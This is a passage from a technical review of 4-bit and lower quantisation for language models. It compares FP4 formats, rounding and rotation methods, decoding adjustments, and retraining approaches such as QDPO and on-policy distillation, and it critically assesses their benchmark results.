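MMLU scores, which measure knowledge, recovered less than chat scores. Llama-2-7B scored 41.3% on MMLU at 16 bits, 29.2% with MXFP4-PoT, 33.6% with MXFP4 and an FP8 scale, and 36.3% with AMXFP4. Counting only the points above the floors of each test (25% on MMLU and 1 on MT-Bench), AMXFP4 kept 69% of the MMLU score and 88% of the chat score. The comparison isn't exact, because the MMLU figures are for the base model and the MT-Bench figures are for its chat version. Still, a quantised model that chats almost as well as the original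 may have lost a good deal of its knowledge.

Another of the paper's results, on a set of 13 long-input tests called LongBench-E, is weaker than it looks. On texts above 8,000 tokens, AMXFP4 averaged 30.6 and MXFP4 with an FP8 scale averaged 28.3. Most of that gain comes from Qasper, a test with questions about scientific papers, where the AMXFP4 copy scored 34.3 and even the 16-bit model scored only 21.4. The average gain over the other twelve tests is 0.4 points.

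### NVFP4 at the same size

Lee and colleagues report that AMXFP4 beats NVFP4, but they base this on a version of NVFP4 with its blocks stretched from 16 values to 32. The real format takes the same 4.5 bits per value as AMXFP4, and here the result is different:

| Model and test | 16-bit | AMXFP4 | NVFP4 | NVFP4 with separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 41.3 | 36.3 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
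| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 50.5 | 45.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 62.0 | 52.8 | 54.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, CSQA | 64.9 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, CSQA | 67.3 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, CSQA | 69.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 64.9 |

NVFP4 scored higher in five of the six comparisons, and it already runs on Blackwell chips. Adding separate scales, the idea behind AMXFP4, raised NVFP4's MMLU scores by 1.8 to 3.3 points (last column), but it also increased the format's size to 5 bits per value.

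These losses are larger than those in other studies of NVFP4. Llama-3-8B lost 7.4 points on MMLU here, while two other teams measured losses of 4.5 and 3.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B with plain rounding. Lee and colleagues also quantised the multiplications inside attention, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Better rounding for existing chips

Egiazarian and colleagues looked for the best results existing 4-bit hardware can give. Their analysis explains why MXFP4 loses more accuracy than NVFP4. NVFP4's scale is fine enough to place a block's largest value almost exactly on 6, the top of the grid, so that value keeps nearly 8-bit precision. In MXFP4, the largest value can land anywhere in the coarse upper part of the grid or beyond it. MXFP4 therefore stores outliers less accurately, and outliers strongly affect the result of a multiplication.

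MR-GPTQ rotates the weights and activations within each block, searches for better scales and then rounds the weights with GPTQ. Keeping the rotation inside the block is important because a wide rotation spreads an outlier into blocks that had none. With plain rounding, Llama-3.1-8B in MXFP4 kept 87.8% of its 16-bit score. Rotating inside the blocks raised this to 89.3%, but QuaRot, which mixes channels across blocks, lowered it to 79.7%. Lee and colleagues also found that a wide rotation raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 6.5 to 10.1.

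The next table gives the percentage of the 16-bit score that each model kept, averaged over MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, with weights and activations at 4 bits:

| Model | NVFP4, RTN | NVFP4, MR-GPTQ | MXFP4, RTN | MXFP4, MR-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.9 | 87.3 | 67.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.4 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
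| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 97.4 | 93.7 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.5 | 98.9 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 98.3 | 91.8 | 95.6 |

MR-GPTQ helped all seven models in MXFP4 but only three of the seven in NVFP4, where plain rounding was already good. Model size matters as much as the method. The 1B model lost at least an eighth of its score in every column, while the 70B model never lost more than about 3%.

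Qwen3-32B's low figure for MXFP4 comes mainly from GSM8K, where its score fell from 92.0% to 72.3%. Its other three scores fell by less than 4 points each. With rotation and plain rounding, the model scored 93.0% on GSM8K.

The method adds little delay. Egiazarian and colleagues rotate the weights in advance. They rotate the activations as the model runs, in the same step that quantises them. On a B200, an NVIDIA server chip, Llama-3.3-70B ran up to 2.2 times as fast in MXFP4 as at 16 bits.

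Ben David, Meir and Ordentlich (2026) point out in *OSFP4* that FP4's relative error is smallest when every value in a block falls within a fourfold range. Blocks of 16 rarely meet that condition, so their method stretches some channels and shrinks others, as SmoothQuant does, while also choosing the block scales. They report higher average accuracy than the methods they compared it with, including MR-GPTQ, at 94% to 97% of standard NVFP4's prefill speed.

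A simpler method, Four Over Six, scales each block so that its largest value lands on either 6 or 4. Using 4 avoids the wide gap between those two codes. Suppose another value in the block is five sixths of the largest. If the largest is at 6, this value falls at 5, halfway across the gap, and rounding changes it by 20%. If the largest is at 4, it falls at 3.33 and rounds to 3, an error of 10%.

### More precision for the activations

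The most direct remedy for damage from 4-bit activations is to store them in more bits. In *K2-Horizon*, 8-bit activations removed almost all of the 0.74-point loss that 4-bit ones caused in the 375B model. IFEval is the closest to chat of the three benchmarks behind that figure, and the model scored 90.0% on it at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights, it scored 88.7% with 4-bit activations, 90.3% with 8-bit ones and 91.7% with 16-bit ones. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so the 1.3-point drop with 4-bit activations is about one standard error.

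All three copies take up the same memory, but the team released the one with 4-bit activations because Blackwell chips do fast 4-bit multiplication only when both weights and activations are at 4 bits. Over seven benchmarks, the NVFP4 release scored 0.6 points below the original for the 375B model and 1.1 points below for the 32B model.

The 375B model also needed a different calibration procedure. NVFP4's scale for a whole activation tensor is based on the largest value recorded while the model processes sample text, but each token in this model passes through only 8 of the 192 routed experts in a layer. A rarely used expert may receive too few sample tokens to include its largest inputs, which would then be clipped when the model is used. The team therefore sent every sample token through every expert. This can make the scale larger than necessary and round small values more coarsely, which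 they judged less harmful than clipping. They give no scores for a copy calibrated the ordinary way, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Meng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ARCQuant*, get extra precision from 4-bit hardware by storing the activation channels with outliers twice. If the scale is 1 and a value is 5.2, FP4 stores it as 6, with an error of −0.8. ARCQuant stores that error in an extra 4-bit channel with its own, smaller scale, and copies the matching weights. The matrix multiplication then adds the correction automatically:

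Y ≈ Q(X) · Q(W)ᵀ + Q(R) · Q(W_o)ᵀ

R is the error left in the outlier channels, W_o contains the weights for those channels, and Q means rounding to NVFP4. Two rounds of 4-bit rounding have about the same worst-case error bound as one round of 8-bit rounding, because each round leaves at most about 1/4 of the error range, so two rounds leave at most about (1/4)² = 1/16.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the MMLU score from 61.6% with plain NVFP4 rounding to 62.6%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss from the 16-bit score of 65.2%. Qwen2.5-32B came closer to its 16-bit score, with 82.6% against 83.3%. Meng and colleagues also tested the Llama model with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. It scored 61.1%, slightly below plain NVFP4 with both weights and activations at 4 bits, so the more precise activations did not make up for the poorer weight format.

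None of these NVFP4 results comes from open-ended chat. Egiazarian and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and choosing the right ending or word for a passage. Meng and colleagues report perplexity, multiple-choice accuracy, coding and mathematics. The K2 Team adds IFEval and harder science questions. The results show that rounding error fell, which should also mean fewer token flips, but any improvement in the replies is an inference.

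Below 4 bits, the number format may have to change. Sukthanker and colleagues replaced groups of weights with entries from a learned table, called a codebook. At 2 bits per weight in Llama-3.1-8B, the relative squared error was 0.25 with plain rounding and 0.08 with a codebook of eight-number entries. One such 2-bit copy of Phi-4-mini, with no further training, averaged 61.8% on seven question-answering tests, compared with 71.0% at 16 bits. Two-bit copies kept about 90% of the 16-bit question-answering scores in every model family, but on tasks that require writing, Phi-4-mini kept only 51% and Llama 62%.

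### Beam search

Beam search might undo some token flips, although, like other decoding settings, it leaves the rounding error in place. It keeps several partial replies at once, extends each and retains those with the highest total probability. In the cyclist example, where "Wear" and "Always" were tied, the software could extend both openings before choosing between them.

The earlier Mi:dm-7B study, by a team that overlaps with AMXFP4's, tried beam search. The lose-rate was 0.58 with one beam (ordinary greedy decoding), 0.52 with three and 0.58 with five. With roughly 90 counted comparisons per setting, each rate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the dip at three beams is no evidence of a benefit. Beam search also uses the quantised model's probabilities to compare partial replies. If rounding has given a poor reply a high probability, a wider search may only find that reply more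 reliably.

### Repetition penalties and learned temperatures

A presence penalty discourages repetition by subtracting a fixed number from the logit of every token that has already appeared in the reply. Qwen recommends a penalty of 1.5 for its quantised models to prevent endless repetition. At a temperature of 1, this divides the probability of a used token relative to an unused one by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The penalty doesn't grow with further repeats, so a loop can continue if its next token is far more likely than any unused one. The penalty also applies to names, symbols and common words that a good answer has to repeat.

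*TempQuant* tests adjusting the sampling temperature instead. The software divides all the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so raising the temperature shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the others. Quantisation has a similar effect. The next-token probabilities of a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, were on average as spread out as those of the original at 0.74.

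Lowering the temperature usually brings the copy's probabilities closer to the original's when both models rank the same token first, but it makes the error worse when the top token has flipped. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the copy gives the wrong token 60%, the original's top token 30% and a third token 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduces the probability of the original's top token to 23% and raises the wrong token's to 73%. Because flipped tokens account for most of the KL divergence, the best single temperature can be higher than the usual one.

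*TempQuant* finds that temperature by comparing the two models' probabilities on a few hundred unlabelled replies. It also adjusts top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. For the 3-bit Qwen3-4B, it replaced the recommended temperature of 0.6 with 1.01 and turned top-p off. The results, in per cent, are:

| Setting | MATH accuracy | MATH replies at the limit | GPQA accuracy | GPQA replies at the limit |
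|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, temperature 0.6 | 23.7 | 89.0 | 11.1 | 93.4 |
| Qwen's recipe with presence penalty | 33.8 | 67.0 | 17.7 | 65.7 |
| Learned setting | 51.0 | 47.5 | 23.7 | 12.1 |
| Learned setting with presence penalty | 53.5 | 29.0 | 23.7 | 7.1 |

Both methods mainly stop replies from running on to the length limit, and they work best together. On the science test GPQA, the share of replies that hit the limit fell from 93.4% to 7.1%, but accuracy rose only to 23.7%, which is no better than guessing among the four options (about 25%).

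Results for other models also suggest that much of the gain comes from breaking loops. The learned setting raised the MATH score of a 3-bit Gemma 4 31B from 70% to 90%, but the gains did not carry over to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which rarely repeats itself. Qwen3-4B lost much less accuracy in MXFP4 than at 3 bits, so there was less to recover. A typical 4-bit chat model that doesn't loop therefore has little accuracy to gain, though its probabilities may move closer to the original model's.

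Changing the temperature can't reverse a token flip, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves their order unchanged. With greedy decoding it has no effect, so it couldn't have changed any of the replies that Lee and colleagues printed. With sampling, it can only make the original model's top token more likely to be chosen. *TempQuant* also tests choosing a new temperature for every token. This removed 84% of the KL divergence in the 3-bit copy when the method had access to the original's probabilities, but those aren't available in normal use. The practical version has to use the shape of the copy's own probabilities to estimate whether a token has flipped.

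## Fixes that retrain the quantised model

Unlike decoding settings, further training can reverse a token flip, because it changes the weights. Most training methods for quantised models are designed to improve benchmark accuracy. After tracing the altered replies of Mi:dm-7B to flipped tokens, Lee and colleagues designed a method for conversation, called quantisation-aware direct preference optimisation (QDPO).

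### How QDPO works

QDPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on pairs of replies that people have ranked. QDPO doesn't need people, because it ranks each pair by which model wrote it:

1. The 16-bit baseline and the 4-bit copy answer the same prompts. Lee and colleagues took 50,000 English prompts from a public set of dialogues by the AI company Anthropic, and 21,155 Korean prompts from another set.
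2. The software labels the baseline's reply as preferred and the copy's reply as rejected.
3. Training raises the probability that the copy gives to the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_q(y_w | x)] − β · log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_q(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the baseline's reply and y_l the copy's reply. π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole reply, and π_q is the probability that the quantised copy assigned to it before training. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in probability.

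At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6, the expression in brackets is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if two replies start with the same words, those words cancel when the loss compares the replies. The loss therefore acts only from the first flipped token onwards, which is where Lee and colleagues locate the damage. If the two replies are identical, everything cancels and they provide no training signal.

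Rounding makes the training itself awkward. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. The software keeps a high-precision copy of each weight, computes the reply with the rounded value, and then updates the high-precision copy as if rounding had not happened:

∂loss/∂w ≈ ∂loss/∂ŵ

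where w is the high-precision weight and ŵ its rounded value. With a scale of 0.10, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.30. Four updates of 0.003 bring it to 0.352, which rounds to 0.40. Small updates that have no effect singly can therefore add up to a different 4-bit code.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Lee and colleagues justify the automatic labels with a theorem. If y₁ is the baseline's most probable reply and y₂ is the quantised copy's, then y₁ is preferred to y₂ with a probability of at least one half. The proof takes its definition of preference from DPO and treats the baseline as the ideal model:

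p(y₁ preferred) = σ( β · [ log (π_fp(y₁) / π_fp(y₂)) − log (π_q(y₁) / π_q(y₂)) ] )

π_fp is the baseline's probability. The first logarithm can't be negative, because y₁ is the baseline's top reply, and the second can't be positive, because y₂ is the copy's. The bracket is therefore at least zero and σ at least one half.

The algebra is correct, but "preferred" here refers only to how much more typical a reply is of the baseline than of the copy. Suppose the baseline gives its own reply a probability of 4% and the copy's reply 1%, while the copy gives them 2% and 5%. The bracket is log 4 + log 2.5 = 2.30. The formula then gives a 91% preference for the baseline's reply with β at 1, but 56% with β at 0.1, whereas a reader's opinion of the two replies wouldn't depend on a training setting.

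If we instead treat the 4-bit copy as the ideal model and the baseline as the one to be corrected, the same proof shows that the copy's reply is preferred. So the theorem assumes, rather than shows, that the baseline is better. It also requires each model's most probable whole reply, which greedy decoding can miss because it chooses one token at a time.

GPT-4 chose the reply from the round-to-nearest copy of Mi:dm-7B in about a quarter of the MT-Bench comparisons that had a winner. If the training prompts are similar to MT-Bench's, training teaches the model to avoid the better reply in about a quarter of the pairs with a clear winner.

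Where answers can be checked, replies can be labelled by quality instead. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also trains quantised models with DPO, using mathematics problems. In each pair, the preferred reply is a correct answer and the rejected reply is a wrong answer from the quantised model. Most chat requests have no answer key, so this approach is hard to apply to them.

### How much chat quality QDPO restored

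Lee and colleagues compared each copy with its own 16-bit baseline on MT-Bench. The table gives lose-rates under their tie rule, then how many comparisons the QDPO copy won and lost. All copies except the last have 4-bit weights.

| Model | RTN | AWQ | QDPO | QDPO wins | QDPO losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi:dm-7B, English | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 53 | 44 |
| Mi:dm-7B, Korean | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 45 | 61 |
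| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 40 | 53 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0.50 | – | 0.46 | 38 | 55 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B, 3-bit | 0.62 | – | 0.53 | 35 | 65 |

QDPO lowered the lose-rate in every row, but only two of the five improvements over round-to-nearest are clearly larger than chance would produce. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the English improvement for Mi:dm-7B is more than four standard errors from zero, and the improvement for Vicuna-7B is about two and a half. On Vicuna-7B, QDPO did no better than AWQ, which needs no training.

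Marks out of ten also rose for Mi:dm-7B, the model with the largest gain. QDPO raised the round-to-nearest copy from 3.52 to 3.96, but the AWQ copy only from 3.75 to 3.87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. QDPO has less to repair when the rounding is better, and these copies all use one coarse scale per channel. QDPO's effect on a well-made 4-bit copy of a recent model is unknown.

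A second set of marks, with slightly different averages, gives the scores by category:

| Category | 16-bit | RTN | QDPO | QDPO minus 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5.82 | 4.13 | 4.74 | −1.08 |
| Roleplay | 5.61 | 5.53 | 5.13 | −0.48 |
| Reasoning | 3.37 | 3.06 | 4.31 | +0.94 |
| Mathematics | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.40 | −0.31 |
| Coding | 1.11 | 1.56 | 2.28 | +1.17 |
| Extraction | 3.63 | 2.56 | 3.08 | −0.55 |
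| STEM | 5.24 | 4.39 | 5.69 | +0.45 |
| Humanities | 6.26 | 5.75 | 5.63 | −0.63 |
| Average | 4.09 | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.06 |

The average, 4.03, is almost back to the baseline's, but only because gains in three categories offset losses in five. Writing recovered about a third of its loss, while coding ended at twice the baseline's score. With ten questions per category, none of these differences is reliable by itself. Still, the average doesn't show that the copy writes as well as the original.

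### A different model, not a restored one

QDPO is meant to align the quantised copy with its baseline. Under greedy decoding, a perfect copy would write the same replies as the baseline, so every comparison should be a tie. The QDPO copy of Mi:dm-7B won 53 comparisons and lost 44. The training improved the copy's replies overall, but GPT-4 distinguished them from the baseline's as often as before, calling 59% of comparisons a tie both before and after training under MT-Bench's original rule.

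The token probabilities in the printed examples also differ from the baseline's. For the first word of the cyclist's safety rules, the QDPO copy gave "Wear" 65.2% and "Always" 14.6%, a gap about three times as wide as in the baseline it was meant to follow. In the answer about the circle of fifths, it was less confident than the baseline, giving "musical" 29.5% and "visual" 23.0%. The loss rewards a wider gap between the replies but sets no target for its size.

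QDPO repaired both flips, and some of the text improved too. The list of cyclist's rules has short headings again. When asked which personality traits a social media marketing job requires, the QDPO copy explains each trait and names "Adaptability" once instead of repeating it to the end. The answer on the circle of fifths opens correctly but then describes a relationship between "the notes of the octave", without mentioning fifths.

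Other replies got worse. When asked for four headlines about bio-energy, the round-to-nearest copy wrote four and scored 8 out of 10, while the QDPO copy wrote one and scored 4. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happened because QDPO training rejects every reply by the quantised model, including the good ones. When asked to count how often three words appeared in a passage about the Amazon, the QDPO copy listed the words without counts, then added phrases and place names from the passage.

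### Adapters and the price of training

Training all the weights takes much more memory than running the finished model. Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that full quantisation-aware training of Llama-3.1-8B needs 112 GB for the 16-bit teacher, the student, its gradients and the optimiser state. The finished 4-bit weights take about 4 GB.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed for training by freezing the quantised weights and training small extra matrices beside them. With LoRA, QDPO gave Mi:dm-7B a lose-rate of 0.43, close to the 0.40 from full training, and cut the memory for the model during training from 56 GB to 14 GB. But Lee and colleagues list this version as running at 16 bits for both weights and activations, so it doesn't run as a 4-bit model. Its 1.33 billion extra parameters would add about 3 bits per original weight even if the software stored them separately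 at 16 bits and kept the rest at 4.

Sukthanker and colleagues avoid this extra storage by training only numbers that the quantised format already contains, such as its scales or codebook entries. A short round of this training raised their 2-bit Phi-4-mini's question-answering average from 61.8% to 63.8%. *QATFactory* (2026), an open training framework for NVFP4, MXFP4 and llama.cpp's Q4_K formats, reports that LoRA still does worse than training all the weights, even with larger LoRA matrices.

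### Distillation

QDPO trains the copy to favour one of two replies. Knowledge distillation gives the copy much more information, because the copy learns to match the baseline's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. The usual loss is the KL divergence between the baseline (the teacher) and the quantised copy (the student).

Lee and colleagues trained a distilled copy of Mi:dm-7B for comparison, with the same number of English prompts and the same learning rate as QDPO. Its lose-rate was 0.53, between AWQ's 0.58 and QDPO's 0.40. The difference from QDPO is about two standard errors, so it is suggestive but not certain. FLASK, with its much larger set of prompts, gives a steadier comparison:

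| Skill | 16-bit | RTN | AWQ | Distillation | QDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve skills | 2.96 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.85 | 2.92 |
| Completeness | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| Metacognition | 2.89 | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.86 |
| Efficiency | 2.33 | 1.99 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.13 |
| Correctness | 2.24 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 2.21 | 2.17 |

QDPO recovered about three quarters of the average loss, and distillation recovered a third. QDPO did best on completeness and metacognition, but AWQ and distillation beat it on correctness. This is the best evidence for QDPO, though it comes from one model and one learning rate.

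Larger trials since then favour distillation over ordinary quantisation-aware training, in which the model learns from example texts instead of a teacher. In an NVIDIA report, *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same model and data. The model given ordinary training predicted held-out text as well as the 16-bit model, with a loss of 0.408 for both, but it behaved differently, with a KL divergence from the 16-bit model of 0.311. The distilled model had a slightly higher loss, 0.416, but a KL divergence of only 0.004.

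The difference matters for models trained in several stages. In the next table, the AIME problems are from 2025, and "Direct" means NVFP4 without further training.

| Model and test | 16-bit | Direct | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, AIME | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, IFEval | 87.5 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2, AIME | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
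| Nemotron Nano 9B V2, IFEval | 90.3 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| AceReason Nemotron 7B, AIME | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

AceReason learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Ordinary training on older example solutions undid part of that learning and left the model 12.6 points worse than direct quantisation did. Distillation on the same kind of examples recovered most of the loss, because the teacher's probabilities still reflected what it had learned through reinforcement learning.

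For the same reason, the choice of training text matters little. AceReason scored 62.0 on AIME after distillation on code alone, the same as with code and mathematics. Even random tokens gave 60.0, slightly above the direct copy. A larger teacher didn't help. The 9B Nemotron model scored 71.5 with its own 16-bit version as teacher and 69.8 with a 12B teacher.

Xin and colleagues tested up to ten checkpoints of each training run and reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks. This favours the trained models over direct quantisation, though not distillation over ordinary training. The effects were also much smaller for instruction-following than for mathematics. Direct quantisation lowered IFEval scores by only about half a point, and distillation didn't recover the loss for the 9B model. None of the tests used a judge to assess open-ended conversation.

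### Mistakes on confident tokens

In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether near-ties are the right target for reasoning models. They had a 16-bit and an FP4 model take turns choosing tokens. The combination recovered much of the accuracy lost to quantisation when the 16-bit model chose the tokens it was confident about, but little when it chose only the uncertain ones.

Most of the tokens that the model predicts with high confidence are digits and operators. Quantisation rarely changes which token ranks first at these positions, but it gives the alternatives more probability, so random sampling picks a wrong one more often, and a single wrong digit can ruin a solution. If rounding lowers the top token's probability from 99.9% to 99.5% at each of 1,000 such positions, the expected number of errors rises from one to five.

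This is compatible with the token-flip account of Mi:dm-7B's replies. In chat, an uncertain word can determine whether a reply becomes an explanation or a bare list, whereas a mathematics test is scored only on the answer. The two studies concern different kinds of damage, so a remedy for one may not help the other.

The ReQAT method first trains the model on worked solutions at 16 bits, then trains it with rounding switched on, using the same solutions again. It also rewards confidence at positions where the model is already fairly sure. These are the results for R1-Qwen-14B on 120 AIME problems, with the best score from each method's training budgets:

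| Version | MXFP4, W4A16 | NVFP4, W4A4 and 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| Original at 16 bits | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Direct quantisation | 50.4 | 50.1 |
| 16-bit model after extra training | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| The same, then quantised directly | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| Quantisation-aware training | 62.3 | 58.9 |
| ReQAT, full method | 68.0 | 65.6 |

Most of ReQAT's lead over the original model comes from the extra mathematics training, which also helps at 16 bits. The fair comparison is with the 16-bit model after that training, which ReQAT equals or slightly exceeds. R1-Llama-8B is an exception, where ReQAT reached only 41.9 in NVFP4, against 48.8 for the 16-bit model with extra training. Reusing the same solutions seems important. In the weight-only setting, two-stage training scored 67.3 with the same solutions and 62.6 with different ones.

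The paper also lists a distilled MXFP4 copy at 54.3, well below ordinary quantisation-aware training. This does not conflict with NVIDIA's results if the teacher was the original model, which scored 56.8, because a student that only imitates its teacher can't be expected to score much higher.

### Training on the model's own replies

Ordinary distillation usually trains the student on fixed text. When the student writes a reply, its own errors soon produce contexts that the training text doesn't cover. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and quantisation makes it worse by adding errors at every step. A repetition loop is an extreme case, because well-written training text contains no loops and the student therefore has no examples of how to leave one.

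On-policy distillation closes the gap by training the quantised student on replies it generates during training. The 16-bit teacher provides the target probabilities for each next token in those replies, including the tokens after a mistake. QDPO only partly closes it. Its rejected replies come from the quantised model, but they are generated once, before training starts, and each is marked only as worse overall.

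Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, show how much this matters below 3 bits. They stored half of the weights at 4 bits and half with three possible values each, for an average of 2.79 bits, and used 8-bit activations. They then trained the model with ordinary distillation, followed by on-policy distillation. For Qwen3-0.6B on MATH-500, with greedy decoding, the results are:

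| Version | Replies ending in repetition | Replies at the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 12% | 27% | 27.2% |
| Ordinary distillation | 70% | 95% | 10.4% |
| Then on-policy distillation | 17% | 53% | 24.2% |

The first two columns cover 200 of the problems. Training the model on its own replies removed most of its loops, but it still ran out of tokens about twice as often as the baseline. On the easier GSM8K problems, its repetition rate fell from 30% to 2%, matching the 16-bit model's rate.

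Two features of this experiment make the cause less clear. The teacher was the larger Qwen3-1.7B, because the 0.6B model's own 16-bit version was too weak to teach much. The on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers. A second experiment avoids the first problem by using the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B to teach its own quantised version. The quantised model scored 20.6% on MATH-500 after ordinary distillation. More of the same training raised this to 23.2%, while an equal number of on-policy steps instead raised it to 45.6%. The 16-bit model scored 54.4%. The reward may still explain part of the gain, although the teacher's signal made up almost all of the loss in the run for which Chen and colleagues plot both.

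The on-policy stage also takes little compute once a usable model exists. For Qwen3-4B at 1.88 bits, it took 57 GPU-hours, compared with 820 for the ordinary distillation before it. It can't replace that first stage, because a model that has only been rounded to these bit-widths writes text too poor to be worth correcting.

*Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on repetition in a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B. After 100 steps of on-policy training, the share of repeats among tokens beyond the first 8,000 in a reply fell from 21.1% to about 1%. The benefit shrank as precision rose. For Qwen3-8B, the average over nine benchmarks was higher than the best competing method's by 10.3 points at 2 bits and 1.4 points at 3 bits. On IFEval at 3 bits, the advantage was less than 0.1 points.

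Retraining a 4-bit model may therefore help little with short replies, but there is more lost performance to recover in long tasks with many turns. *SteerDistill* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 4-bit weights in agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 53.5 at 16 bits and 46.4 with GPTQ. Distillation on fixed data raised the 4-bit score to 48.5, and on-policy distillation raised it to 50.4.

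In on-policy training, a student may never find the right action by itself. When the quantised agent had four attempts at each point where it had diverged from a successful run, it chose correctly at least once only 9.6% of the time. Cui and colleagues therefore had the teacher write a hint about what the student had overlooked, which raised the figure to 82.3%. They then trained the student to make the same choice without the hint. The resulting 4-bit model averaged 53.2, almost the same as the original. On τ²-Bench, where the agent helps a simulated customer over several turns, it scored 31.8, compared with 32.6 at 16 bits and 26.9 with GPTQ.
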